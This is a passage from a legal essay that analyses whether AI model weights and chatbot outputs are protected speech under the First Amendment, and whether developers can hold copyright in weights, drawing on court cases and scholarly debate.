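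The aeronautical charts she preferred as a comparison come from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The Ninth Circuit distinguished them from a book about mushrooms, calling the book "pure thought and expression" and likening a chart to a compass. The legal scholar Robert Post, whom she also cites, explains that a chart invites its users to depend on it. Weights fit the compass comparison better than charts do, because a pilot has to look at a chart, while people can use weights without reading them.

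### How much functional use is too much

The third step is the easiest to accept as a description. Even CDT, which defends open models, provides evidence for it. Meta reported more than 100 million downloads of its Llama models by December 2023, and companies such as Dell and Wells Fargo were beginning to use open models for internal coding and knowledge management. Rozenshtein called weights "the actual technology item itself" in a later article on export controls, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes.

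Rozenshtein argues that code is speech only where its expressive function outweighs its functional role. He describes a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but places weights well on the non-speech side. Trevino and Nikolich likewise call weights "predominantly functional". Of the judges in the code cases, Judge Nelson came closest to Rozenshtein's test in his *Bernstein* dissent, which focused on the code's main purpose. The majority rejected the view that any degree of functionality disqualifies code as speech.

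Krause did not compare amounts of expression and function either. Her rule depends on the particular use that a law burdens. A research team's expressive use of a file would therefore still count even if the same file had a million commercial downloads. A company with no expressive use of its own might not benefit from the team's. To exclude all weights from protection as speech, a court would have to adopt the predominance test or find, wrongly, that nobody uses weights expressively.

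### Conduct and the history of technical secrecy

Trevino and Nikolich conclude that disseminating weights is better understood as conduct, partly because people do not use them as a medium of communication. They add that security researchers describe weights as high-value operational assets that others may steal or misuse. That is a reason to guard weights, but it has little bearing on whether they are speech, since a film is speech even when its unreleased master copy is a valuable asset.

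Law professor Doni Bloomfield argued, in an article with Rozenshtein and Peter Salib that Paradis quotes, that weights "will almost never be the expression of any human being". Bloomfield's *Export Controls as Intellectual Property Regulation* (2026) shows that the US government has used export controls for more than a century to manage the security risks of inventive information. These controls cover information in patent applications and trade secrets. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette's Jotwell review of an earlier draft adds that the Patent Office can bar applicants from disclosing their own inventions at all.

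Given this history, the government can accept that weights are information and argue that it has long restricted information of this sort. This argument does not depend on whether anyone can read weights.

Applying this history to an open release raises two difficulties. Ouellette asks whether limiting such controls to industrial intellectual property is enough to prevent First Amendment harm, or whether it undervalues the speech interests in patent and trade-secret cases. Bloomfield describes the government's power as part of a bargain with people who seek industrial property rights, and a developer who gives its weights away may not be seeking any. The history therefore supports controls on secret weights more strongly than it supports a ban on publishing weights.

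### The case made by CDT and Mozilla

In February 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on open-weight models. CDT and Mozilla led the joint letter on openness, dated 25 March. According to Mozilla (2024), nearly 50 organisations and academics signed it. They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had represented Bernstein, and Bruce Schneier, whose book had started Karn's dispute. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley also signed, although they doubt that weights contain enough human authorship for copyright.

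*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* makes a brief, cautious constitutional claim that broad export controls "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". A footnote adds that courts may find such controls on weights unjustified, as they did for encryption source code, and cites *Junger* and the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion. The signatories did not explain why the courts' reasoning about source code should extend to numbers that people do not read. Rozenshtein wrote his article in response.

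CDT addressed the problem in the longer comment that it filed two days after the letter. It conceded that weights are not code and that people cannot comprehend them directly, and it accepted that this might prove important, since earlier courts had cared whether computer scientists could read the code. It described weights as something like a complex database of the connections between tokens. (This is loose, as most weights connect units inside the network.)

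CDT then argued that weights may be more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human language or imagery, and users who "read" them with inference software receive a wide range of expressive content. On this view, weights are "not only expressive but uniquely so". CDT added that listeners have a right to receive speech even if neither the developer nor the model counts as the speaker. In the same consultation, the Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models.

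The argument about reading explains why people value weights, but it locates the expression in the outputs rather than in the file. A model's answer to a tax question depends on the question as well as the weights, and nobody had written that answer when the developer posted the file.

Rozenshtein can accept much of this without calling weights speech. He compares weights to the object code of a video game. In his view, that code is not itself protected, but the government still could not ban the game's sale. If people have a First Amendment right to use models, a ban on sharing weights might violate that right. He doubts the argument would help most users, since they use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights.

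### Language models as pure speech

Paradis published a more ambitious argument in July 2024. He limits it to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding or the game Go would get whatever protection scientific data gets.

He builds on his distinction between algorithms as instructions and weights as data. Courts usually treat limits on distributing instructions as limits on expressive conduct and apply the milder *O'Brien* test. They have upheld penalties for spreading instructions on tax evasion and on making illegal drugs. The government therefore has considerable room to regulate algorithms. He argues that a language model's weights represent a large body of human speech, and laws on creating, compiling or spreading speech normally face strict scrutiny.

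His other main support is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media companies' choices about what their users see. The Supreme Court said that a company engages in expression when it selects and presents other people's speech. Paradis reads this as applying even when algorithms do the selecting at enormous scale, and he argues that people who choose training data exercise similar judgement. If both the training data and its selection are expressive, language models should deserve no less protection than "the sum of their parts". Laws aimed at a model's size, design or distribution would then have to survive strict scrutiny.

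Oddly, this would give a model's weights, which people cannot read, strict scrutiny, but give the readable source code that runs the model only intermediate scrutiny. Rozenshtein would protect the source code but not the weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, also list a model's algorithms and outputs among the parts that the First Amendment may protect to some degree. Since even the toy unit's numbers can be described as both data and instructions, that distinction cannot justify such a large difference in scrutiny.

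Training a model on speech also does not automatically make its weights speech. A table of how often each letter appears in *Hamlet* is derived entirely from protected speech. If the First Amendment covers the table, that is because the table gives readers information about *Hamlet*.

The analogy with *NetChoice* is also imperfect. A social media company shows its users posts that other people wrote, while a person who downloads weights does not receive the training texts in a form that anyone could browse. Curation is a good reason to protect a developer's choice of training data from the government, but that choice is less directly connected to the weights than an editor's choices are to a newspaper.

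Paradis's argument about China is stronger. Chinese authorities audit both a model's training data and its answers, and developers remove politically sensitive material before training. This shows that a government can control opinions by controlling weights. If an American legislature tried the same, a court could strike down its law for viewpoint discrimination, as in *Sorrell*, without deciding that all language models are pure speech.

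### A character made on purpose

Developers now do much more than select texts. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. The companies consult some outsiders when they write such documents, according to an article in Lawfare. Anthropic says its constitution "both expresses and shapes who Claude is".

The First Amendment plainly covers such a document, and publishing it shows what the company values. The document also weakens any claim that people have almost no influence on what a model is like. Bloomfield and his co-authors, however, were writing about what weights "might communicate in their raw form", and a company can succeed in making a model candid even if no one can find that candour in the weights file.

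Influence alone does not make something the influencer's speech. A trainer deliberately shapes a guide dog's behaviour, but the dog is not a statement by the trainer. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because a model trained on a constitution produces language that can show the constitution's values. But people learn those values from the model's outputs or, if they never run it, only from the constitution. A developer who wanted weights to count as its own expression would do best to show that recipients study the weights to learn how a written set of values changed the model.

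### Three coefficients in a journal

If weights could never be speech, a great deal of ordinary science would be in trouble. Suppose economists survey workers and print this table in a journal:

| Variable | Coefficient (dollars per hour) |
|---|---|
| Constant | 4.00 |
| Years of schooling | 1.50 |
| Years of experience | 0.20 |

This is a linear regression, which predicts one quantity from others by multiplying and adding:

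wage = 4.00 + 1.50 × schooling + 0.20 × experience

For a worker with 12 years of schooling and 10 of experience, the predicted wage is 4 + 18 + 2 = 24 dollars an hour. The toy unit makes the same calculation before it applies its cut-off, with its bias in place of the constant. A computer finds the three coefficients by minimizing the sum of the squared prediction errors. Nobody chose the schooling coefficient of 1.50, and an employer could load the table into a payroll program.

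Yet the First Amendment surely covers the journal's decision to print it. So the government must show more than that a machine calculated some numbers, or that the numbers can operate a machine.

The regression table is speech because of what readers learn from it. Each coefficient is labeled, so an economist can see that an extra year of schooling is associated with $1.50 more an hour among workers of equal experience. In a large network, the inputs and outputs have names, but most weights connect unnamed units. The regression also normally has a single best solution for a given dataset, so its coefficients do not depend on where the calculation began.

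The comparison therefore defeats the claim that weights can never be speech, but it does little to show that a model with trillions of weights is speech. It also suggests that the same numbers could be speech in one use and not in another. If the economists sent the three coefficients straight to the payroll program as a settings file, a court following Krause might well find that doing so communicated nothing to anyone.

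### Weights in a book, for study and in protest

In Philip Karn's dispute, the State Department controlled the export of a disk but not of the book containing the same code. A publisher could try to avoid export controls in the same way, by printing a model's weights. At 1,000 numbers to a page and 500 pages to a volume, a model with 100 million weights would fill 200 volumes, and one the size of Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 million. Almost anyone who wanted the smaller set would scan it back into a computer.

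Printing the weights would still give the publisher an advantage, because courts ordinarily start by treating a book as speech and the government would have to explain why this one was different. But the numbers are no easier to understand on paper, so if Krause's questions apply to the file, a judge has good reason to ask them about the book too.

Weights released for study have a much stronger claim to be speech. A university group might post several versions of a small model, saved at different points in training, along with a paper on how an ability develops. The group would be communicating with other scientists, who would examine the weights to test its explanation. That is close to the use of source code in *Bernstein*, except that the scientists need software to examine the weights. A court that refused First Amendment coverage here would have to say that scientific communication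 is covered only when people can read it unaided, which would exclude much modern data.

A protester who posts weights has an easily identified message. But in a passage that Krause quotes, the Supreme Court has long refused to treat "an apparently limitless variety of conduct" as speech merely because someone intends a message. Even if a court agreed with Rozenshtein that the First Amendment applies, the protester would still face the *O'Brien* test. The protester could express the same opposition to AI regulation by posting a harmless model instead of a dangerous one. The result could change if officials prosecuted only people who posted weights in protest, because the government's interest would then appear to be in suppressing the message.

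### A large release under the Third Circuit's test

Suppose a Pennsylvania company wants to post the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3, along with a technical report and code for running it. It sues to block the hypothetical ban on publishing dangerous weights. The ban does not restrict the report or the code, so the company must show that posting the weights is itself expressive. A court would then apply Krause's five considerations.

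Weights are neither source code nor object code, but they are technically closer to object code because people do not read them. The company's one good reply is that no more readable version of trained weights exists. A programmer can explain a conventional program by sharing its source code, but anyone who wants to study exactly what training produced needs the weights themselves.

To address use in context, the company would have to explain what recipients do with the file. Most would load it into inference software, and many would train it further. Some researchers would study its internal workings, and the company should name them and describe their methods, since Defense Distributed lost after saying very little about how people used its files.

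The speaker and the audience are harder to identify in a public download than in an exchange between two laboratories, because the company offers the file to everyone and a computer processes it first. *Corley* would help the speech argument when the recipients are programmers who can learn from the weights, but not when a business installs the model to sort invoices.

A release can have several purposes and still be covered under Krause's approach. The company could say it wants other scientists to check the claims in its report, but its marketing might undermine this if it promoted the weights only as a cheap replacement for a rival's service.

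Finally, the company must say what the weights communicate. Answering "information about artificial intelligence" would repeat Defense Distributed's mistake, and answering "how this model behaves" would invite Kerr's padlock objection. A better answer would be a finding that others can test by examining the weights, such as that a particular training method left a traceable change inside the network. The government would reply that the report already states the finding.

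A company that pleaded only the size of its model and the number of downloads would probably lose at this stage, but one that documented its exchanges with researchers would have a reasonable chance of showing that the First Amendment covers that use. If it did, the government would have to justify the ban, because the ban has no exception for research.

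## Speech rights in what a model says and in using it

A limit on weights could violate the First Amendment even if weights are not speech, because a law that burdens a tool can also burden what people express with it. In *Minneapolis Star and Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that publications used, without treating those materials as speech. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 worth of paper and ink each year, so only a few large newspapers paid the tax. The Court held that a state needs a compelling reason to single out the press for a special tax, but it did not object to newspapers paying the same sales tax as everyone else.

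*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) supports Rozenshtein's comparison of weights to the object code of a video game. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The Court struck down the law because games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and it did not have to classify the games' code.

Extending these cases to weights requires showing that using a model involves speech that somebody has a right to make or hear, and that limiting weights seriously burdens that speech. Scholars have mostly debated whose speech a model's outputs are.

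### The developer as speaker

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The company chooses training sources and corrects answers with human feedback to get reliable answers, much as a publisher hires reporters to get reliable news. They doubt how far this comparison extends, because companies also influence their speech by firing people, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect every dismissal. Barthold has fewer doubts and treats the choice of training data and guardrails as editorial control, like that of a newspaper editor or parade organiser.

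The law professor Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), replies that developers build general-purpose models to express almost anything, including opinions the developers would reject. He compares a model's outputs to a child's words, which are not the parents' speech. He also argues that companies have speech rights only because the people in them do, so if no employee is speaking through the model, the company is not speaking either.

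Salib's reply works well for a recipe or an explanation of tax law. It works less well if a company has trained its model not to take sides on abortion, because each refusal then follows a policy the company chose. A developer's claim to be the speaker is strongest for such answers, which are a small share of what a model produces.

*Speech Certainty* (Austin and Levy, 2025) proposes a test that would exclude even those answers. Under this test, something counts as speech only if the speaker knows what she said when she said it. She may choose her words badly or be misunderstood, but she must know what the words were. A programmer who writes conventional rules can know what the program will output, but machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote and that sometimes give unwanted results. A platform that uses a trained filter to remove hate speech will still publish some, without knowing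 where or when. Austin and Levy conclude that the output of such systems is not the programmer's speech.

This test has the advantage that a judge could apply it without deciding whether a model thinks, but it classifies some programs oddly. The toy unit has only four possible inputs, so whoever trains it can check every output in advance. A chess program made entirely of handwritten rules, however, can play a move its author never foresaw. Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of possible inputs, and conventional programs can have a great many. The test also does not exclude a user who reads a model's answer and then publishes it, because she knows what she is saying.

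### The user as speaker

People use models to draft and edit their own writing. Volokh and colleagues compare this to filming the police in public, which several appeals courts have held is protected by the First Amendment. The camera is not speaking, but its owner can show others what it records. Volokh and colleagues would protect AI programs as fully as the internet and social media. Mark and Scher, who are more sceptical about protecting outputs, also accept that human speech does not lose protection because someone amplifies it through a model.

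Salib agrees that a model can be a tool for speech but denies that its answers are usually the user's own speech. Someone who asks for a poem wants words she has not thought of, and the poem is no more hers than if a friend had written it. He puts models in the same class as loudspeakers, television cables, and paper and ink. Laws on such tools usually face intermediate scrutiny and must leave "ample alternative channels for communication".

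Salib adds that a law regulating tools can refer to content without facing strict scrutiny. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a zoning rule for cinemas that showed adult films because the city's stated reason was to prevent crime. He would apply the same reasoning to a rule against outputs that help people make chemical weapons.

Paper and ink are an awkward example for him, since the Court demanded a compelling reason for Minnesota's tax on them in *Minneapolis Star*. But that tax singled out publishers, while a noise limit applies to anyone with a loudspeaker. A special tax on chatbots that summarise the news would resemble Minnesota's tax. The hypothetical ban on dangerous weights is closer to the noise limit, because its threshold depends on the harm a model could do, and the ban would cover even a model that nobody used to write anything.

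### Listeners without a speaker

Volokh and colleagues consider the listener's interest the strongest argument for protecting AI outputs. Americans have a right to read what foreign governments and dead authors wrote, even though neither has First Amendment rights. If a state restricted AI output that criticised the government, it would keep readers from arguments they might find persuasive. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that restricting a chatbot injures the person who wanted the information, such as a patient asking about a diagnosis or a tenant asking about her legal rights.

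Salib accepts that listeners have rights, but argues that these rights are weak when the speaker has none. He and his opponents disagree about a handful of Supreme Court cases:

| Case | Speaker | Would-be listener | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) | A foreign government | An American who wanted a Chinese magazine | The Court struck down a rule that made him return a postcard before he could receive it |
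| *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) | A Belgian Marxist | American professors who had invited him | The Court upheld the refusal to let him enter the country |
| *Pell v. Procunier* (1974) | Prisoners in California | Journalists | The Court upheld a ban on interviews with prisoners whom the journalists chose |

In *Mandel* and *Pell* the government needed only a good reason, and Salib thinks the same should be true of AI outputs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards *Mandel* as a special case about immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which a union organiser living in the United States had speech rights of his own and defeated the government's attempt to deport him.

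*Lamont* is harder for Salib to explain. He reads it as a case about making dissidents identify themselves, but the Court referred to "the addressee's First Amendment rights", and the sender had none. In *Mandel* and *Pell*, Americans could still read what the speakers wrote, so those decisions are a poor guide to a law that would stop people from receiving certain answers at all. They are a better guide to a law that blocks one way of receiving those answers but leaves another available.

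### Outputs as something other than speech

Atkinson and colleagues argue that listeners have little or no right to receive a model's output. Because a model has no intention to communicate, they see no speaker and no speech for that right to cover. Mark and Scher use the example of a falling tree, which does not become a speaker because someone hears it. Atkinson and colleagues add that no binding American precedent protects, as speech, something made without significant and intentional human involvement. They allow an exception where a developer directs a model to produce a particular output, but a trivial filter would not qualify.

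Unlike a falling tree, a model answers questions. Lyons argues that courts have required expression to communicate something but have not required a human to compose it at that moment. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) objects that denying protection removes human agency from the exchange. Even Salib thinks it matters little whether a model can "really" speak, because readers can get hypotheses and political claims from it either way. The lack of precedent is also weak evidence, since until recently judges rarely had to consider fluent text without a human author.

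Atkinson and his colleagues argue that outputs are not speech and that users have no right to receive them. If so, a law ordering every chatbot to praise the governor would seem to restrict nobody's speech. A court would probably still find a way to strike it down, perhaps as viewpoint discrimination under *Sorrell*. A listener's right would be a simpler basis for that result, and a court can recognise one without finding a human author for every sentence.

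Listeners have firmer textual support in international law than in American law. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) extends the debate to the international right to freedom of expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights expressly includes the freedom to receive information through any medium, although states may restrict it where necessary for purposes such as national security.

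### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first American court to consider whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output did not settle the question. A teenage boy in Florida killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

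On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the developer of Character A.I. to rely on its users' speech rights. She compared it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she found that the developer had not explained why a language model's output is speech. It had compared its chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, without showing that they shared the features that led courts to protect those media. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left the developer free to argue the point again later.

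Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The design claims included Garcia's complaints that the app did not confirm users' ages and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. A later court could draw the same distinction even if it held that outputs are speech, although the line is hard to draw when the alleged defect is that a chatbot sounds too human.

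The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory, and Barthold thinks it absurd to doubt that words strung together are speech. The criticism is partly fair, because readers plainly get ideas from chatbots. But the developer relied mostly on analogies when it asked Conway to dismiss every claim before anyone had gathered evidence. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

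### What Moody left open, and the disputes of 2026

Conway relied on a concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Austin and Levy stress that the majority limited its conclusion about social media companies' expression to "the current record". In a footnote, the majority also declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned in her concurrence that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets it determine what is hateful. She left these questions unanswered. Barthold thinks that requiring a human choice behind each output is legally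 wrong and unworkable.

In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, considered a question that *Moody* had left open. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had asked him to block a state law that restricts personalised feeds for children. He refused, finding that the companies had not yet shown their feeds to be expressive. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as saying that relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" is not an expressive judgement. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) reports that he regarded the feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests.

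Davila's reasoning could weaken developers' claims that outputs are their own speech, since a chatbot, like a feed, responds to what each user wants. It is less relevant to listeners' rights, because a chatbot composes an answer that its user may not be able to find anywhere else, rather than selecting from existing posts as a feed does.

Chatbot developers have also had to defend lawsuits over particular answers. On 24 July 2026 Google failed to end conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation case over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). AI outputs may still be protected speech. Volokh argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that they probably are, but that the usual exceptions, including defamation, still apply.

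OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment as a defence in a lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she contested this defence in federal court.

The dispute most like one over weights involves a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in pictures. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the law reaches far beyond abuse because it has no exception for consent or for images that nobody shares. One critic of the law said a chatbot would break it if she asked the chatbot to replace her sundress with a bikini in her own photograph and it did so. If she is right, a rule about a tool would prevent harmless expression. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that the judge ruled against xAI because it had waited almost three months to sue,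 and did not decide whether the law reaches too far.

### From using a model to holding its weights

Even if a court recognized a right to use AI models, the hypothetical ban would not affect access through a company's servers. A user who can still ask the same model the same question and get the same answer has lost little, so the ban looks more like the restrictions in *Mandel* and *Pell* than like a law against the answers themselves. Under intermediate scrutiny, hosted access would be a good example of an alternative channel.

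This reply is weaker under strict scrutiny, because leaving open another way to speak does not normally save a law that fails that test. It also assumes that somebody hosts the model, which the ban would permit but not require. A university laboratory might be able to post a file but not to pay for servers for thousands of users, and a company might withdraw an old version that a historian or auditor still wanted to query.

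Someone who runs a model on her own computer can ask about an illness or an unpopular cause without leaving a record on a company's server. Barthold cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. He concedes that the decision rests partly on the privacy of the home, but argues that people should be able to consult a language model there too. Salib's reading of *Lamont* also supports this argument, though perhaps more than he would want. If the government may not make readers identify themselves before they receive propaganda, it should hesitate to limit them to models that require an account.

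But *Stanley* concerned possession, and the hypothetical ban covers only publication. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Court refused to extend *Stanley* into a right to distribute obscene material. *Reidel* is not decisive, because lawful answers from a model deserve more protection than obscenity, but it shows that a right to keep something at home need not include a right to supply it. The ban would also have a limited practical effect on home use, because few people could run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, and they could still download any model below the danger threshold.

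If a company makes its hosted model refuse to discuss a subject, users have no First Amendment claim against the company, because the amendment restrains only the government. If Barthold is right that guardrails are the company's editorial choices, the government also could not easily order the company to make the model answer. Users of hosted models therefore have the least recourse under the theory that gives developers the most freedom, which makes it more valuable for them to have their own copy of a model.

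The government might also pressure the host. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know their contents, because booksellers would respond by stocking fewer books and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold applies this reasoning to AI companies and warns that a government could rewrite a model's answers "quickly, silently, and at scale". This would be easier with a few hosts than with thousands of people who held the weights.

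A company could directly challenge government pressure to change its model's answers, and a ban on publishing weights does not itself dictate any answer. But users cannot sue over a change they never notice. Evidence that officials were already pressuring hosts would give a court good reason to doubt that hosted access was an adequate substitute for published weights.

The speech claim is strongest for people who want to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on their own examples. Volokh and colleagues suggest that when individuals or small groups carefully shape a model to reflect their views, it may become a conduit for their ideas. For example, a political movement could train a model on its pamphlets to argue the movement's case. The model's outputs might fit the exception that Atkinson and colleagues make for outputs a developer directs, but the movement would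 still fail Austin and Levy's test because it could not know in advance each sentence the model would produce.

A host that offers fine-tuning as a service can still refuse the movement as a customer or forbid the changes it wants. With the weights, the movement can fine-tune the model without a host's permission. But a user with the weights can also train away the guardrails that stop a model from helping with a weapon, so the government's safety reason is strong here too. The movement probably does not need a model above the danger threshold to argue about politics. If the threshold were so low that no capable model remained available for fine-tuning, however, the government would find it much harder to claim that the ban left people an adequate way to speak.

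## Do developers hold copyright in their weights?

The First Amendment may protect a developer's release of weights from government restriction, but it doesn't stop others from copying, altering or selling them. To prevent that, a developer needs a property right. Copyright is the natural candidate because, unlike a trade secret, it survives publication. By mid-2026 no American court had squarely recognised copyright in model weights, and Sidley Austin lawyers write in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) that weights are unlikely to qualify.

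### What the Copyright Act requires

US copyright covers original works of authorship fixed in a tangible form. A file on a disk counts as fixed, so the arguments are about whether weights are original works of authorship.

Numbers can be a work, since the Copyright Act's definition of literary works includes works expressed in numbers. The Act separately defines a computer program as "a set of statements or instructions" for use, directly or indirectly, in a computer to bring about a certain result. The toy unit's three numbers arguably fit that definition. They do nothing until the code loads them, but the word "indirectly" seems to cover that. A sceptic would call them data, like the figures in a spreadsheet. Even if they count as a program, that does little to establish a developer's copyright, because a program also needs an author and some originality.

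The leading case on originality is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural published a telephone directory, and Feist copied about 1,300 of its listings, including four fake ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court ruled against Rural. It said that even a slight amount of creativity is enough for copyright, but held that names and numbers are facts, that listing them alphabetically took no creativity, and that hard work, or "sweat of the brow", earns no copyright. Spending $100 million on a training run therefore gives a developer no better claim to copyright than making the ten corrections that trained the toy unit.

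Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", however it is expressed. A programmer who writes a sorting routine owns the copyright in her wording of the code but not the method of sorting. It is hard to say what in a model's weights would correspond to that wording.

### Henderson and Lemley's argument

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright mostly does not protect weights, because they lack human authorship and are functional. They compare the developer, who does not set the individual values, to someone who instructs a commissioned artist, an analogy the Copyright Office had used for people who prompt image generators. They add that even if the weights contain some human authorship, the numbers are probably still functional.

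People can't read weights, but they can't read object code either, and copyright protects it. In *Apple Computer v. Franklin Computer* (1983), Franklin had copied Apple's operating-system programs to make a compatible computer. The Third Circuit held that Apple could own the copyright in a program in object code, even one stored in a chip, and that being an operating system does not by itself make a program an unprotectable method. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ from object code because they are not compiled from source code that a person wrote.

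Training arrives at values that nobody specified, so a developer would stretch the idea of a compiler too far by replying that the training code and data are the source and training is the compiler. A compiler works rather like the printer in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991). A man told the printer in detail how to prepare a map, and the Third Circuit treated him as the author because the printer only had to transcribe his expression.

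The argument from function is less convincing. The Kluwer Copyright Blog regards it as the harder obstacle in European law, because each weight is an instruction that a developer can express only as a number. But a function rarely requires one particular set of numbers. The toy unit learned two sets of weights that compute AND, and doubling every weight in the first gives a third (2, 2 and −3). A large network has vast numbers of equivalent settings. There is therefore room for choice, but nobody chose among the possibilities for expressive reasons, so authorship remains the problem.

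Henderson and Lemley also consider some indirect claims to copyright in weights. A developer might argue that weights are a compilation of its training data. *Feist* allows copyright in a creative selection of material that others own, but scraping everything a program can reach on the internet is not a creative selection. Deliberate filtering might give the dataset narrow protection, but this would not automatically extend to the weights. A developer could instead make its model memorise texts that the developer owns, then claim the weights as a copy of them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would argue this, because copyright owners use the same theory against AI companies.

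The code that runs a model is the easiest part to protect by copyright, but protecting it does little to stop someone from using the weights. Inference software is fairly simple, and many programs can load the same weights, so someone who takes them can run them with other software.

### The case for creative control

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley starts with *Burrow-Giles Lithographic v. Sarony* (1884). A company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that the picture had no author because it came from a machine. The Supreme Court held that the photographer was the author, even though the camera formed the image, because he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies, and evoked the expression he wanted.

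Besides selecting data and setting goals, developers make such choices in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They write example answers, judge drafts and revise the process when they dislike the results. This work might take months. *Feist* requires only a slight amount of creativity, so it seems harsh to hold that none of this work qualifies.

That creativity is hard to find in the weights. Anyone who looks at Sarony's photograph can see the pose and the draperies. A developer that writes ten thousand sample conversations owns the conversations, but to claim the weights it would have to identify some expression of its own in the numbers. Wanting a model to be candid or funny is only an idea. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, an appeals court held that a charity which commissioned a sculpture and gave detailed suggestions had contributed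 unprotectable ideas, which did not make it a joint author.

Developers may have a better argument for copyright in small, deliberate changes to the weights. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that researchers can sometimes edit particular behaviours quite precisely. If those edits were expressive enough for copyright, a developer wouldn't need copyright in the rest of the file, because anyone who copied the whole file would copy the edits too. The developer would still have to show that the edits were more than technical adjustments, and a copier might be able to undo them. This is probably the most that developers can claim on the basis of creative control under current law, and no court has tested it yet.

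### The Copyright Office's report and *Thaler*

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), which many people cite in this debate, draws conclusions about AI outputs, not weights. The Office concluded that copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material, or material where a person had too little control over the expressive elements. It found that prompts alone do not give enough control with current, generally available technology. People can still hold copyright in their creative arrangement or modification of an output, and in any work of their own that remains perceptible in it. The Office recommended no new right for AI-generated material.

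The U.S. Copyright Office's report describes weights in its technical background as the numerical values that, together with code, make up a model. Its conclusions don't address whether anyone can own them. The report can be extended to weights only by analogy, with the training data and goal treated as the prompt and the weights as the resulting picture.

Developers are like people who write prompts in that both describe what they want and let a program work out the details. But the Office was considering users of a finished system they do not control, while a developer designs the training process, measures the result and can start again. A court that considered this extra control important could accept everything in Part 2 and still find some authorship in weights. As Chambers notes, courts also do not have to defer to the Office's guidance.

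The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) is binding within its circuit but settles even less about weights. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture and listed his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Judge Millett pointed out that the Act ties the length of copyright to an author's life and gives rights to an author's widow or widower, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, so the ruling stands (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

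Under *Thaler*, a company cannot name its training program as the author of the weights. A sensible company would name its engineers and rely on the rule that treats an employer as the author of what its employees create at work. The D.C. Circuit stressed that people can own works they make with AI, and that the author must be whoever "created, operated, or used" the system. The court did not decide whether Thaler qualified as the author by making and using the machine, because he had waived that argument. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes that the human-authorship rule will have a "thin" practical effect.

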